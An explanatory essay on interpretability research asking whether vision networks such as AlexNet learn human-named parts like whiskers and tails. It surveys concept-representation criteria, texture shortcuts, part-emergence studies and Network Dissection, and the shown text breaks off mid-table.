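# Whiskers, tails and abstraction: whether vision networks learn the features people see

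## How an image network works, and what counts as learning a part

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for what it shows. Most modern ones are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. In a 2012 contest using about a million web images in 1,000 classes, a neural network almost halved the error rate of the best competing methods, and the approach then took over computer vision (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015, *Deep learning*). Nobody writes code that defines what makes something a cat, as Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* points out. When people explain how they recognise a cat, they tend to mention whiskers, ears and a tail. If a network labels cats correctly, does anything inside it stand for whiskers or a tail?

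The answer depends a lot on what "stand for" means, which is hard to define without some idea of what is inside the network.

### From a photograph to a label

Caffe, a software library for neural networks, comes with a photograph of a cat and a trained network, CaffeNet, whose design follows the 2012 winner. The software first scales the photograph to 227 by 227 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for blue, green and red, so the input is a block of 154,587 numbers. The software also subtracts the average value of each colour over the training images, so zero means an average amount of that colour rather than none.

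CaffeNet is a *convolutional network*: it slides small learned filters over the image, layer after layer. A filter in the first layer is a block of 11 × 11 × 3 weights, 363 numbers in all. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products, and adds one more learned number, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₆₃x₃₆₃ + b

A patch that resembles the filter's pattern gives a large positive z, and a patch with light and dark reversed gives a negative z. Rectification then sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so the output is max(0, z). Each filter moves across the image four pixels at a time, producing a 55 × 55 map with one output per position. The first layer has 96 filters and therefore 96 maps. A filter, which is a single learned pattern, and its map together make one *unit*, also called a channel. The unit's output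 at each position in the image is its *activation* there.

Pooling comes next. The network keeps only the largest activation in each small window of a map, three by three here. This shrinks the maps to 27 × 27 and discards exact position, so an edge that shifts by a pixel or two produces much the same output. The second layer's 256 filters slide over these smaller maps instead of over pixels, so they can respond to arrangements of first-layer patterns. Three more convolutional layers follow, with 384, 384 and 256 units. A last round of pooling leaves 256 maps of 6 × 6, or 9,216 numbers. These numbers pass through two layers of 4,096 neurons and a final layer of 1,000, which produces one score per class. Each neuron in these three layers takes input from everything in the layer before. The last step, softmax, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which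 gives 1,000 probabilities that add up to one.

For the cat photograph, the five highest probabilities are for tabby (0.31), tiger cat (0.24), Egyptian cat (0.12), red fox (0.10) and lynx (0.07). None of these outputs means simply "cat", but the three domestic cats add up to 0.67. A red fox has pointed ears, whiskers, a tail and fur, and the probabilities alone don't show which of these features put it in fourth place.

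An activation's *receptive field* is the area of the photograph that can affect it. In CaffeNet's first layer, this area is 11 pixels across. It grows with depth because each layer gathers from several positions in the layer below. Calculated from the filter and window sizes, it is 51 pixels across in the second layer and 163 in the fifth. A fifth-layer unit could therefore respond to a whole tail that runs across half the picture, but a first-layer unit can't, however it is trained. For ResNet-50, a later and deeper convolutional network, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives a receptive field of 483 pixels, about twice the width of CaffeNet's entire input. These figures are upper limits. According to *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a pixel's influence falls off in a bell curve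 from the center of the receptive field, and only a fraction of the field has much effect.

The weights start out random. In training, the network produces scores for a labelled image, an error function compares the scores with the correct label, and an algorithm calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error. The algorithm then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over many small batches of images. In Quanta Magazine's geometric description, every photograph is a point in a space with one dimension per input number, cat photographs occupy a complicated region of that space, and training adjusts a boundary until it surrounds the region. The procedure doesn't specify features such as tails or require the boundary to follow anything a person would name.

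Unlike a convolutional network, a *vision transformer* cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, took the design almost unchanged from language processing. Their smallest model, with 16-pixel patches, divides a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches, converts each into a list of 768 numbers, adds a learned code for the patch's position, and puts one extra list, the classification token, at the front. In each of 12 layers, every list takes in a weighted sum of information from all the lists, with larger weights for those that match it better, and a small network then processes each list separately. The class scores come from the final state of the classification token. A unit here is one entry in these lists, with one activation per patch. The design builds in far fewer assumptions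 about images. A convolutional network applies the same filter everywhere and combines neighbours first, whereas a vision transformer has to learn from data even which patches are next to each other. It overtook convolutional networks only after training on far more than the usual 1.3 million images. It also doesn't have to work from small areas up to large ones. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image the exchange reaches, which is their analogue of the receptive field, and found that some of the parallel exchange operations in the lowest layers already drew on most of the image, while others stayed local.

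### The edges-to-objects account

LeCun and colleagues give the textbook account of what the layers compute. The first layer detects edges at particular orientations and places. The second detects motifs, which are small arrangements of edges. The third may assemble motifs into combinations that correspond to parts of familiar objects, and later layers would detect objects as combinations of those parts. To detect a cat, the network would combine thin lines into a fan of whiskers, then combine the whiskers with ears and a tail.

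Two photographs of a Samoyed, a white wolf-like dog, can differ in nearly every pixel if the pose and background change, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose can be nearly identical. A shallow classifier that works straight from pixels cannot group the two Samoyeds and separate the wolf. The layers between the pixels and the final classification have to discard pose and background while keeping the small differences that distinguish the animals. Detectors for parts would do that well, which is a decent reason to expect a network to learn something like them.

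The account is worded more carefully than its reputation suggests, however. LeCun and colleagues qualify what they say about edges and motifs with "typically", and what they say about parts with "may". They state the hierarchy a second time without hedging, but there they are describing images, in which edges form motifs, motifs form parts and parts form objects, and saying that networks exploit this structure. Whether a network that sorts cat photographs contains anything corresponding to a cat's parts depends on what training produces, and this is what needs testing. The review's illustration of a network classifying a Samoyed doesn't settle the question, because the caption identifies the low-level maps as edge detectors and then goes directly to the class scores.

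### Why people expect parts

The account is appealing partly because people often describe things by their parts. In *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, Tversky and Hemenway (1984) analysed lists collected by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues, who had given people 90 seconds to write down the attributes of a category. Rosch's group had kept the attributes that at least a third of participants mentioned, then had seven judges correct the result. Parts made up 64% of the attributes for everyday categories such as *chair* or *guitar*, but 20% for general ones such as *furniture* or *tool*. Living things showed a similar pattern in the uncorrected lists, with 70% for *bird*, *fish*, *tree* and *flower* against 25% for *animal* and *plant*, though the judges' corrections narrowed the gap to 52% against 40%. The two parts on the corrected list for *animal* were "tail" and "eyes".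 People also tended to think of parts early, with 71% of the parts for the four everyday living categories appearing in the first half of a person's list.

Tversky and Hemenway trace this to a double meaning in the names of parts, which words like "red" and "heavy" lack. A handle is both something long and thin and something to grasp. Parts let people infer what a thing does from how it looks, so they are natural to mention when explaining what it is.

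All this is good evidence about explanation but weaker evidence about recognition, whether by people or machines. Participants were trying to be informative and left out things they knew, such as the trunk, which they listed for *tree* but often omitted for *pine tree*. Tversky and Hemenway allow that visible properties other than parts may matter more for identifying an object, and that parts may matter more to the core of the concept. Murphy (1991) proposed instead that the everyday level is special because its categories are informative and distinctive, and that parts merely tend to accompany those qualities.

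Which features are useful also depends on the categories a classifier has to separate. Parts distinguish one everyday category from another, but the kinds within a category mostly share their parts. When Tversky and Hemenway looked at specific kinds of flower, tree, bird and fish, 75% of the listed attributes were not parts. CaffeNet's top three labels were tabby, tiger cat and Egyptian cat, which all have the same parts. A long tail would help rule out the lynx, which has a short one, but would not help choose among these three. Coat pattern is therefore useful to a network trained on such labels, even if the network also detects tails well.

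### Two criteria, and an imagined tail unit

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) offers a usable definition of what it means for a network to have learned a concept, although he regards trained networks primarily as estimators of conditional probabilities. A piece of a model represents a learned concept if it meets two conditions. The first, coactivation, is that the piece becomes active when the input contains an instance of the concept. The second, functional role, is that removing or altering the piece eliminates or changes the concept's effect on the model's prediction.

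Suppose a researcher finds a unit in CaffeNet's fifth layer whose strongest activations all fall on the tails of cats. Those examples alone can't show whether the unit detects tails in general, only cats' tails, or just a similar shape. To check coactivation, she has to run photographs of cats with their tails in view and cats sitting on their tails, and the activation should be high in the first case and low in the second. If the concept is *tail* and not *cat's tail*, the tails of dogs and monkeys should activate the unit too. If a rope or a snake produces the same response, the unit tracks a long curved strip. A rat's bare tail will show whether the response depends on fur.

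Next she switches the unit off by setting its activation to zero at every position, which is called ablation, and runs the photographs again. Freiesleben asks whether a classifier gets worse at recognizing cats without a unit that seemed to respond to cat heads. If the cat probabilities stay the same, the unit contributed nothing to the labels, even if it responded reliably to tails. If they drop, she still has to check which photographs are affected. The unit meets the definition if the drop is confined to photographs with a visible tail. An equally large drop on close-ups of faces means that the unit carried something else about cats, perhaps fur.

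If removing a unit changes nothing, the result is hard to interpret, because other units may carry the same information and compensate. The researcher would then have to remove the whole group. Freiesleben's definition allows for this, since a "model part" can be a variable, a parameter, a relation or some combination of them. He also accepts that perfect representation is the exception. In practice both tests give numbers, and somebody has to decide how much coactivation and how much damage is enough.

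### Four questions that often pass for one

"Networks don't learn tails" can mean at least four things, and the tail unit helps to pull them apart.

One criterion for learning a part is whether a single unit tracks it. This is coactivation applied to one channel at a time, and it is what most people imagine when they think of a whisker detector.

A network may track tails through a pattern of units even if no single unit does. Suppose one unit responds to strips of fur, another to curved outlines and a third to thin things against a plain background, and all three are active together almost only on tails. The three units together then carry the information that a tail is present, but a search that inspects units one by one would miss it. LeCun and colleagues count this kind of combination among the main strengths of deep networks, because *n* features that are each on or off allow 2ⁿ combinations,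 so ten features allow 1,024.

A network can track tails without using them in its decision. It is just as easy to conclude wrongly that a network does use tails. If painting over the tail in a photograph lowers the probability of *tabby*, the network depended on something in that region, but it may have been a few inches of striped fur that happened to be on a tail.

The double meaning of part names matters when asking whether the network understands what a tail is. A person who knows what a tail is knows that it grows from the rear of the animal, that it moves, and roughly what the animal does with it. For Freiesleben, having a concept includes being able to perform certain tasks with it, and it comes in degrees, as with a child who can add positive numbers but fails on negative ones. Sorting still photographs into 1,000 classes tests very little of this. Other tasks would be needed, such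 as pointing to the tail of an unfamiliar animal or noticing that a cat has two tails. People who infer "no understanding of cats" from "no unit for whiskers" overlook the patterns and the question of what the decision depends on, and they don't test the network on such tasks.

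## The argument that a statistical model has no reason to learn our features

It is possible to argue that image networks don't understand cats without ever looking inside one. The argument starts from how networks learn:

1. Training rewards a network only for good estimates of the probability of a label given the pixels.
2. Good estimates need not pass through the parts people name, such as whiskers or a tail.
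3. Understanding an animal requires grasping its parts and what they are for.
4. So the network does not understand the animal.

Different writers supply different pieces of this argument, and not all of them would accept its conclusion. A network that doesn't need to learn parts such as whiskers and tails may learn them anyway, so the argument also depends on the claim that networks don't learn them.

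### What training rewards

Most classifiers learn by reducing an error called cross-entropy. If the network gives the correct label a probability of q, its error on that image is −ln q, so a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. Suppose that, of all the photographs that look a certain way, a fraction p show cats. A network that gives "cat" a probability of q for these photographs has an average error of

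−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is zero only when q = p. The network therefore does best when its output equals the true proportion of cats.

Freiesleben makes the point for error functions in general. The choice of function determines what an ideal predictor would output, and that output always depends on the probability of the label given the input. If all wrong labels count equally, the ideal predictor names the most probable label. He thinks networks come close to these ideals in many settings, although nobody has proved that they must. The error function doesn't refer to features such as whiskers. Thomas Serre, who studies vision at Brown University, said in the university's *New tool explains how AI ‘sees’ images* (2023), "We don't tell AI systems how to process images."

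The first premise is right about the error function, but the error function doesn't determine which network training produces. Freiesleben notes that when a network has more adjustable weights than training examples, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly. Something other than the fit therefore has to select among them.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) shows this happening in a small experiment. Freeborn trained a transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 110 and 5 give 2. The network was trained on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and on those pairs a memorised table of answers does exactly as well as a general rule for addition. The network soon got nearly all of them right but failed on most of the others, as a memorised table would. Much later in training, its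 accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers usually attribute such jumps to a bias in the training procedure towards simpler solutions, and Freeborn's procedure included weight decay, which penalises large weights.

Whiskers must be part of the simple solution for this to support the view that networks learn them. Addition has one simple rule, but a patch of fur may be a simpler way to identify a cat than an arrangement of face parts. Robert Geirhos, who has run some of the best-known experiments on texture, told The Register (2019) that networks "learn the easiest associations possible", which often means linking small texture-like pieces of an image to a label.

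A statistical model may still learn the features people see, because there are many ways to compute an estimate of the probability of *cat*. A network that first found the whiskers, ears and tail and then weighed them up would also be estimating a conditional probability. Freeborn grants that networks are, taken literally, sophisticated curve fitters. With the rectification described earlier, a network divides the space of possible images into regions and computes a linear function within each. He still argues that some networks understand some of what they fit.

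### Whiskers against fur

How much a network gains from detecting a part depends on what else it can detect. In an invented set of photographs, cats and dogs are equally common. Whiskers are visible in 50% of the cat photographs and 20% of the dog photographs. A certain fur texture appears in 95% of the cat photographs and 5% of the dog photographs.

A classifier that uses only whiskers gets half the cats and 80% of the dogs right, for an accuracy of 65%. One that uses only texture is 95% accurate. A classifier can combine the two cues using likelihood ratios. An observation's likelihood ratio is how often it occurs in cats divided by how often it occurs in dogs. The ratio is 0.50/0.20 = 2.5 for visible whiskers and 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 for their absence. It is 0.95/0.05 = 19 for the texture and 1/19, or about 0.053, for its absence. If the cues are independent within each class, the ratios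 multiply, and because cats and dogs are equally common, the product gives the odds that the photograph shows a cat.

| Fur texture | Whiskers | Combined ratio | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | visible | 19 × 2.5 = 47.5 | 98% |
| present | not visible | 19 × 0.625 = 11.9 | 92% |
| absent | visible | 0.053 × 2.5 = 0.13 | 12% |
| absent | not visible | 0.053 × 0.625 = 0.033 | 3% |

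Texture alone would have given 95% in the first two rows and 5% in the last two. Whiskers move the probabilities a little, but never across 50%, so they never change a decision. To reverse the decision based on texture, they would need a ratio above 19 or below 1/19. This result does not depend on the two cues being independent, because with these percentages whiskers cannot reverse the answer however the cues overlap.

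But training minimizes cross-entropy rather than maximizing accuracy, and adding whiskers lowers the average cross-entropy from about 0.199 with texture alone to 0.189 with both cues, a reduction of 5%. The network in this example therefore has a small reason to learn whiskers. Whether it learns them depends on its size, how long it trains, and how hard whiskers are to detect.

How useful a feature is depends on what the network has to tell apart. Suppose the task is to separate cats from cushions in imitation cat fur, with the texture visible on 95% of both and whiskers on half the cats and none of the cushions. Texture no longer helps, while whiskers alone give 75% accuracy. Artem Khurshudov discussed a similar case in *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears* (2015). Leopards, jaguars and cheetahs have different spots, and he suspected that a network might tell them apart as shapeless pieces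 of texture while knowing nothing about a leopard's jaw or paws. A leopard-print sofa also has the spots, but if the training images contain no such furniture, a network that learned only the spots loses no accuracy on them.

### Features people cannot see

The closest published statement of the argument's second premise is in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, where Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) remark that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With y = 1 for a cat and y = −1 for a dog, the feature's usefulness is the average of y · f(x), which is its correlation with the label. In the invented example, this is 0.90 for texture and 0.31 for whiskers. The simplest training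 error they consider depends on a feature only through this correlation, so it makes no difference whether people have a word for the feature.

Adversarial examples are images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a network changes its answer. Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers on images whose labels matched only these alterations, and the classifiers still did well on ordinary photographs. Features that people can't see can therefore be enough to label images well.

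The features that networks use and people miss shouldn't be dismissed as noise, because they also predict labels in new images. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, makes this point and adds that people may miss them because human vision isn't sharp enough or can't take in fine patterns spread across a whole picture. On this reading, a network that ignores whiskers may be responding to something just as real. Success at labelling is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the features people see. Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, argue that this holds even for networks that predict people's errors and brain signals well.

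*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) starts from the same idea, that training keeps whatever is useful, but reaches the opposite expectation, that networks may learn the parts people see. Windows, wheels and car bodies are useful for finding cars, so a network trained only on whole-image labels may come to represent them. The paper cites a study that reported this in one network.

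Freiesleben expects networks to learn a mixture of features that people use and features that they don't. A network that separates sweaters from shoes could use the overall shape that defines each class, or other cues people use, such as shoelaces. It could also use a knitted texture that people tend to ignore, or a background colour that happens to go with one class in the training photographs. He can rule out that networks learn only coincidental cues like the background colour, because engineers routinely reuse trained networks for new tasks with little extra data, and such cues wouldn't carry over. He acknowledges that the rest is a guess, but he thinks there are probably many more useful features that people don't use than features they do.

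### Whose features?

In a 2023 post on the blog of the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, Robin Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, asks why the nodes of a dog classifier would correspond to a wet nose, ears or fur, as people expect. Twenty Questions opens with "animal, vegetable, or mineral?", but nobody thinks the universe consists of those three ingredients. Western societies once explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, but people would be astonished if a network trained on personality data produced a node for each. Hill argues that what people find obvious depends on their senses and culture, and that by another standard, DNA would determine what counts as a dog.

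Hill also questions whether people know which features they use. Someone who says they recognise a dog by its nose and fur may be going by its gait, the tilt of its head or the nap of the fur. The attribute lists that Tversky and Hemenway analysed are consistent with this, since they record what people think worth mentioning. If Hill is right, the missing whisker unit is much weaker evidence against networks. It would show that the network differs from how people say they recognise things, but perhaps not from how they do it.

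Hill concludes that the search for meaningful feature nodes is misguided, which goes too far. Even if we have no reason to expect a whisker unit, one might exist, and searching is how we would find out. Her own remarks on language also count against her conclusion. Programs that represent words as lists of numbers can combine those for "king", "male" and "female" to get a result close to "queen", and Hill finds this unsurprising because the training text already had human structure in it. Image labels also have some human structure because people chose the categories, and a network trained to reproduce them might learn some of the features behind those choices.

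In *Classifying images: massive parallelism and surface features*, David Chapman (2025) argues that networks get their power from checking for a vast number of simple, shallow patterns in parallel. His claim is bolder than Hill's argument that we have reasons not to expect networks to learn our features, because he describes what they learn instead, and inspecting the networks could prove him wrong.

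Chapman's claim is compatible with a whisker detector, because a fan of thin pale lines is a simple, shallow pattern. It fits less well with a network that represents whiskers as belonging on either side of a nose, on a head with a body behind it. Much of the work Chapman lists concerns texture and altered images, but he also lists *Zoom In* (2020) by Chris Olah and colleagues, the source of the windows and wheels discussed in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Part of the disagreement is over whether to describe the same finding, such as a wheel detector, as a learned concept or as one more pattern on a very long list.

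### What understanding would take

Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at UCLA, has a complaint about neural networks that applies whatever features they use. His 2018 article in Communications of the ACM, *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, contrasts two ways to find the dogs and hats in a picture. A model-based system represents knowledge about dogs and hats and reasons with it. A function-based system, such as a neural network, fits a function from pixels to labels, much as students in a physics lab fit a curve to their measurements.

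He illustrates the difference with a balloon that lifts a lever as it fills with air. Given enough measurements, one can fit a function from the amount of air to the height of the lever, and it may predict very well. But it can't predict what happens if somebody pinches the balloon, because it contains nothing about how the air raises the lever. Similarly, a function may learn that fires set off an alarm without representing whether the cause is heat or smoke. It will then fail when a guest lights a cigarette, though a person can work out what would happen without having seen it.

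Darwiche concludes that some perception tasks were easier than early researchers believed, and that engineers solved them without solving the problem of understanding. He was writing about the networks of 2016 and 2017, but his distinction between performing these tasks and understanding doesn't depend on how accurate the networks were. It also doesn't depend on whether they contain detectors for parts such as whiskers. A network with a perfect whisker detector would still be a function, and it still couldn't determine how a cat would manage in the dark without its whiskers.

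Freeborn thinks the two sides in this dispute mostly talk past each other. One side asks how networks could get things right as they do without understanding, while the other asks how a system that understood anything could make the mistakes they make. He proposes a deliberately minimal definition that could apply to both people and machines. A system understands a property of something if it has an internal model that tracks the property without memorising cases, the model's terms have stable links to the world, and the system can derive predictions from the model. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. A child who reliably sorts unfamiliar pets into cats and dogs has some of it, even if she can't say how.

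The child is a counterexample to the premise that understanding an animal requires knowing what its parts are for. One can reply that she recognises cats but doesn't yet understand them, because real understanding includes knowing that whiskers are for feeling things. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it changes the argument. A classifier that can only output 1,000 scores fails this standard whatever its units detect, so the claims about training and features become unnecessary. If understanding only requires recognition, those claims matter, but a network could meet that standard without detecting whiskers. The original argument seems strong largely because it uses the weaker sense when discussing how networks recognise cats and the stronger sense in its conclusion.

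Even under the thin definition, it is disputable whether fur texture is signal or noise. Freeborn counts texture and background among the superficial cues that a network can exploit without learning the deeper structure of its subject, and he holds that a network relying on them has compressed noise. That is plausible for the background, since a sofa is not part of a cat. But a cat's coat is part of the cat, and in the invented example it would also identify 95% of new cats. Whether texture counts as signal depends on which changes in the images the network must be able to handle. A rule based on texture still works on new photographs of ordinary cats, but it fails on a line drawing or a hairless breed.

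Freeborn concludes that networks often have "fractured understanding". They track real regularities, but in fragments that each work locally and don't match the natural ways of dividing up the subject. For example, a network might identify cats by several kinds of fur, a curve that fits most ears and some pattern nobody has named.

### Tasks that would make parts worth learning

The two-cue example assumes that the network's task is to choose a label. A network that generates pictures has to go from the word "cat" to plausible pixels. With the example's invented numbers, about half of its cats should have visible whiskers, and it can't work out where to put them from the fur alone. A network that writes descriptions benefits from detecting a missing ear if the descriptions it learns from mention one. Freiesleben believes that generative models are a more promising place to look for concepts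 than classifiers, because generating an image requires more concepts.

That is a reasonable expectation, though a network can also learn a part incompletely. The material Chapman lists includes posts from 2022 in which the AI researcher François Chollet discussed generated pictures of horses with extra legs. A network that draws such a horse has learned a lot about what a leg looks like but has not reliably learned that a horse has four.

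## Matching single units to labelled object parts

The most direct way to look for a tail detector is to take photographs in which people have outlined the tails and check whether any unit responds where the tails are. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, did this for 105 parts in AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 contest and the model for CaffeNet. Earlier researchers had reported units that respond to parts, but mostly after looking at only a few images. AlexNet is far behind today's networks, so the numbers below are of historical interest, but anyone counting part detectors has to make the same kinds of choices.

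### Turning units into detectors

The photographs came from PASCAL-Part, a collection in which people have traced the parts of objects. The researchers merged labels such as "front-left wheel" and "back-left wheel", and dropped parts that had ten or fewer examples or averaged 15 pixels or less across. That left 105 parts from 16 classes of object, and they drew a rectangular box around each example. They also made the test easy by using a version of AlexNet with extra training at locating objects, cropping each photograph to the object, and testing on images the network had already seen in training.

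Each peak in a unit's map, meaning a position where the activation is higher than at its neighbours, counts as one detection. The activation there is the detection's score, and the receptive field is the first estimate of its location. In the fifth layer, the receptive field is a square covering most of the object, which is too large to locate an ear. A regressor, here a simple formula fitted to examples, therefore moves and resizes the box. It uses the position of the peak and the nine activations in and around it to predict the centre, width and height of the part. Each pairing of a unit with a part has its own regressor, so that a unit that always fires at the same offset from a tail counts as detecting tails, even if its receptive field also includes the rest of the cat.

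A detection is correct if the area it shares with a labelled box is at least 0.4 of the area the two boxes cover together. The researchers then rank a unit's detections by activation and calculate its *average precision*. Suppose there are three tails, and the ranked detections are right, wrong, right and then always wrong. The share of detections that are correct so far is 1 when the unit finds the first tail and 0.67 when it finds the second. It never finds the third, which contributes 0. The average is 0.56, or 56 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100. A unit scores lower if it misses tails or fires strongly elsewhere.

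One unit might respond to wheels seen from the side and another to wheels seen at an angle, so the researchers also searched for the best group of units for each part. The fifth layer has 256 units and 2²⁵⁶ possible groups, too many to try them all, so they used a genetic algorithm. It starts with 200 random groups and measures the average precision of each group's pooled detections. It then creates a new generation by keeping good groups, mixing pairs of them and making random changes. After 100 generations, the groups had a mean average precision of 24.2 over the 105 parts, compared with 19.0 for the best single units. Taking the same number of top-scoring units gave 18.8, because the best units tend to detect the same views of a part. Using all 256 units gave 9.2.

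### Which parts emerged

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as having emerged if its best group in the fifth layer scored above 30. By this standard, 34 of the 105 parts emerged. The table gives the fifth-layer scores for some parts that emerged and some that did not.

| Part | Best single unit | Best group |
|---|---|---|
| Horse torso | 65.2 | 72.3 |
| Bicycle wheel | 57.1 | 63.2 |
| Cat head | 53.9 | 59.1 |
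| Person head | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| Cow head | 24.6 | 41.7 |
| Cat ear | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Horse ear | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Cat tail | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| Cat eye | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Cat paw | 1.5 | 3.4 |

AlexNet has a good detector for cats' heads and a weak one for their ears, but almost nothing for their tails, even when 24 units are combined. The other layers detect tails no better, with the best group of units reaching 6.3. Eye detection was best in the second layer, at 12.0, perhaps because a smaller receptive field suits a small round shape.

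Tails are also hard for this method. The box around a tail changes size and shape with every pose, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues mention both this variation and a shortage of good examples when discussing dogs' tails. A unit that responded reliably to the tip of a tail could still fail the 0.4 requirement.

Whiskers don't appear in the paper. It doesn't include the full list of 105 parts, but the only cat parts in its main results are the five above, and the rule against tiny parts could have excluded whiskers even if someone had outlined them. So the figure of 34 out of 105 isn't evidence that networks lack whisker detectors.

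Under a more lenient criterion that ignores false alarms, the best group found more than half of the examples for 71 of the 105 parts. Many parts therefore have units that usually fire when the part is present but also fire on other things. In the earlier tail example, the unit responds to tails and also to ropes and snakes.

The count of 34 may also be too high, because the regressor raises the scores for large parts. With the regressor, single first-layer units, whose receptive fields are only 11 pixels across, scored 43 for a cow's torso and 49 for a horse's. Units that small can't recognise a torso, and without the regressor they scored zero. The researchers had cropped the photographs to the animal, so a large box near the middle will probably overlap the torso whatever the unit responded to. A score above 30 is therefore weak evidence that a unit detects torsos, but stronger evidence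 that it detects cats' heads, for which the best first-layer unit scored 17 and the best fifth-layer group scored 59.

### Large parts and useful parts

Average precision was higher for parts that were larger relative to the object, with a correlation of 0.7. But wheels and people's heads scored around 60 although they take up only about 20% of the object. The researchers think this is because these parts are especially useful for recognising the object. To measure usefulness, they blacked out each part in the photographs and recorded how far the score for the correct class fell. This drop correlated with average precision at 0.65.

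The drop also correlated with size (0.87), which isn't surprising, since blacking out a torso removes more of the picture than blacking out an ear. Because size and usefulness are so closely related, the correlations alone can't show which of them makes a network learn a part. The small parts that did well are better evidence that usefulness matters.

How useful a part is for recognising an object also depends on how people photograph that object. The head mattered a great deal for recognising cats and the torso much less, but the torso mattered a lot for horses and cows. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues point out that horses' torsos look more alike than dogs' do, and that pictures of pets are often close-ups that leave out the body. Learning to detect tails would do little to help a network trained on such close-ups recognise cats.

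The training task matters too. Without the extra training at locating objects, AlexNet's fifth layer averaged 23.2 instead of 24.2, so learning to label whole images was nearly enough to produce the same part detectors. A version trained to label scenes such as kitchens and beaches averaged 18.1. Scores also rose with depth, from 9.6 in AlexNet's first layer to 24.2 in its fifth, but deeper networks didn't always score higher. VGG16, with 16 layers, reached 26.1 after training at locating objects but only 22.1 with image labels alone, slightly below AlexNet's 23.2 with the same training.

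### What most units respond to

Counting parts leaves out most of the units, so the researchers also examined each unit. For each of the 256 fifth-layer units and each of the 16 classes, they showed an annotator the ten photographs of that class that activated the unit most, with the active areas highlighted. If at least seven of the ten areas covered the same thing, the annotator named it. When two annotators judged the same class, they chose the same type of answer 79% of the time.

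For an average class, 7% of the units, or about 18, responded to a part. Another 3% responded to background such as grass, and 10% to something else, including colours, textures, pieces of parts and groups of parts. The annotators found nothing consistent for 78%. Some units that matched a part in one class matched a different part in another. One responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that it may track a more general property that people don't notice.

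By this test, 59 of the labelled parts emerged, against 34 by average precision. A unit most easily looks like a part detector in its ten strongest responses, and the researchers think this is why earlier work based on a few images was so optimistic. Annotators could type any name, so they could have identified whisker detectors. They named 29 parts that PASCAL-Part doesn't label, including a horse's forehead and a bicycle's spokes, but the only new cat part was the back.

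Most units contribute little to any one class, so the 7% figure understates the importance of parts. The researchers switched off each unit in turn and called it discriminative for a class if the average score for that class fell by an unusually large amount (more than two standard deviations). About nine units per class met this condition, and 40% of those responded to a part. Switching off all nine together did more damage than switching off the other 247. Part detectors are rare in AlexNet but common among the units that matter most for a class. For cats, most of these units respond to parts of the head.

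### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, developed a method that can label the units of any convolutional network automatically. They combined several collections of labelled images into one with 1,197 concepts. It has labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours, which add up to more than 1,197 because some concepts appear under more than one type. For each unit, they find the level that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. Positions above this level form the unit's active area. They enlarge the active area to the size of the photograph and compare it with the outlines of each concept:

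overlap score = shared pixels / (active pixels + labelled pixels − shared pixels)

If a unit is active over 400 pixels and a tail covers 300, and they share 200, the score is 200/500 = 0.40. If they share only 27, the score is 27/673 = 0.0401. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its score exceeds 0.04, and label it with its highest-scoring concept. So a unit can count as a tail detector even when more than 90% of its active area is off the tail and it misses more than 90% of the tail.

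Network Dissection's threshold is a tenth of the 0.4 that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues require, but the two thresholds apply to different measurements. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues score one box at a time, after the regressor has adjusted it. Network Dissection makes no adjustment and adds up the pixels over the whole collection before dividing. If a unit fires on a photograph that has labelled parts but no tail, the active area there increases the denominator and lowers the unit's score for *tail*.

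An overlap of 0.04 is also well above chance. If 400 active pixels fell at random in a 224-by-224-pixel image, they would share about 2.4 pixels with a 300-pixel tail, an overlap of about 0.003. But a unit that responds to fur, or to the back half of an animal, would easily beat chance without responding to tails specifically.

The overlap score is also low for units that are more specific than the available labels. Suppose a unit fires on exactly a cat's whiskers, which cover 400 pixels, and the collection has an outline for the cat's head, which covers 4,000 pixels, but none for the whiskers. The unit scores 400/4,000 = 0.10 for *head*, and the method records it as a head detector.

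Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, break down the units of AlexNet trained on scenes by type. They use short descriptions that people wrote after looking at the image patches that activated each unit most, so the breakdown doesn't depend on the 0.04 threshold. It includes only units whose description other people accepted.

| Type of unit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
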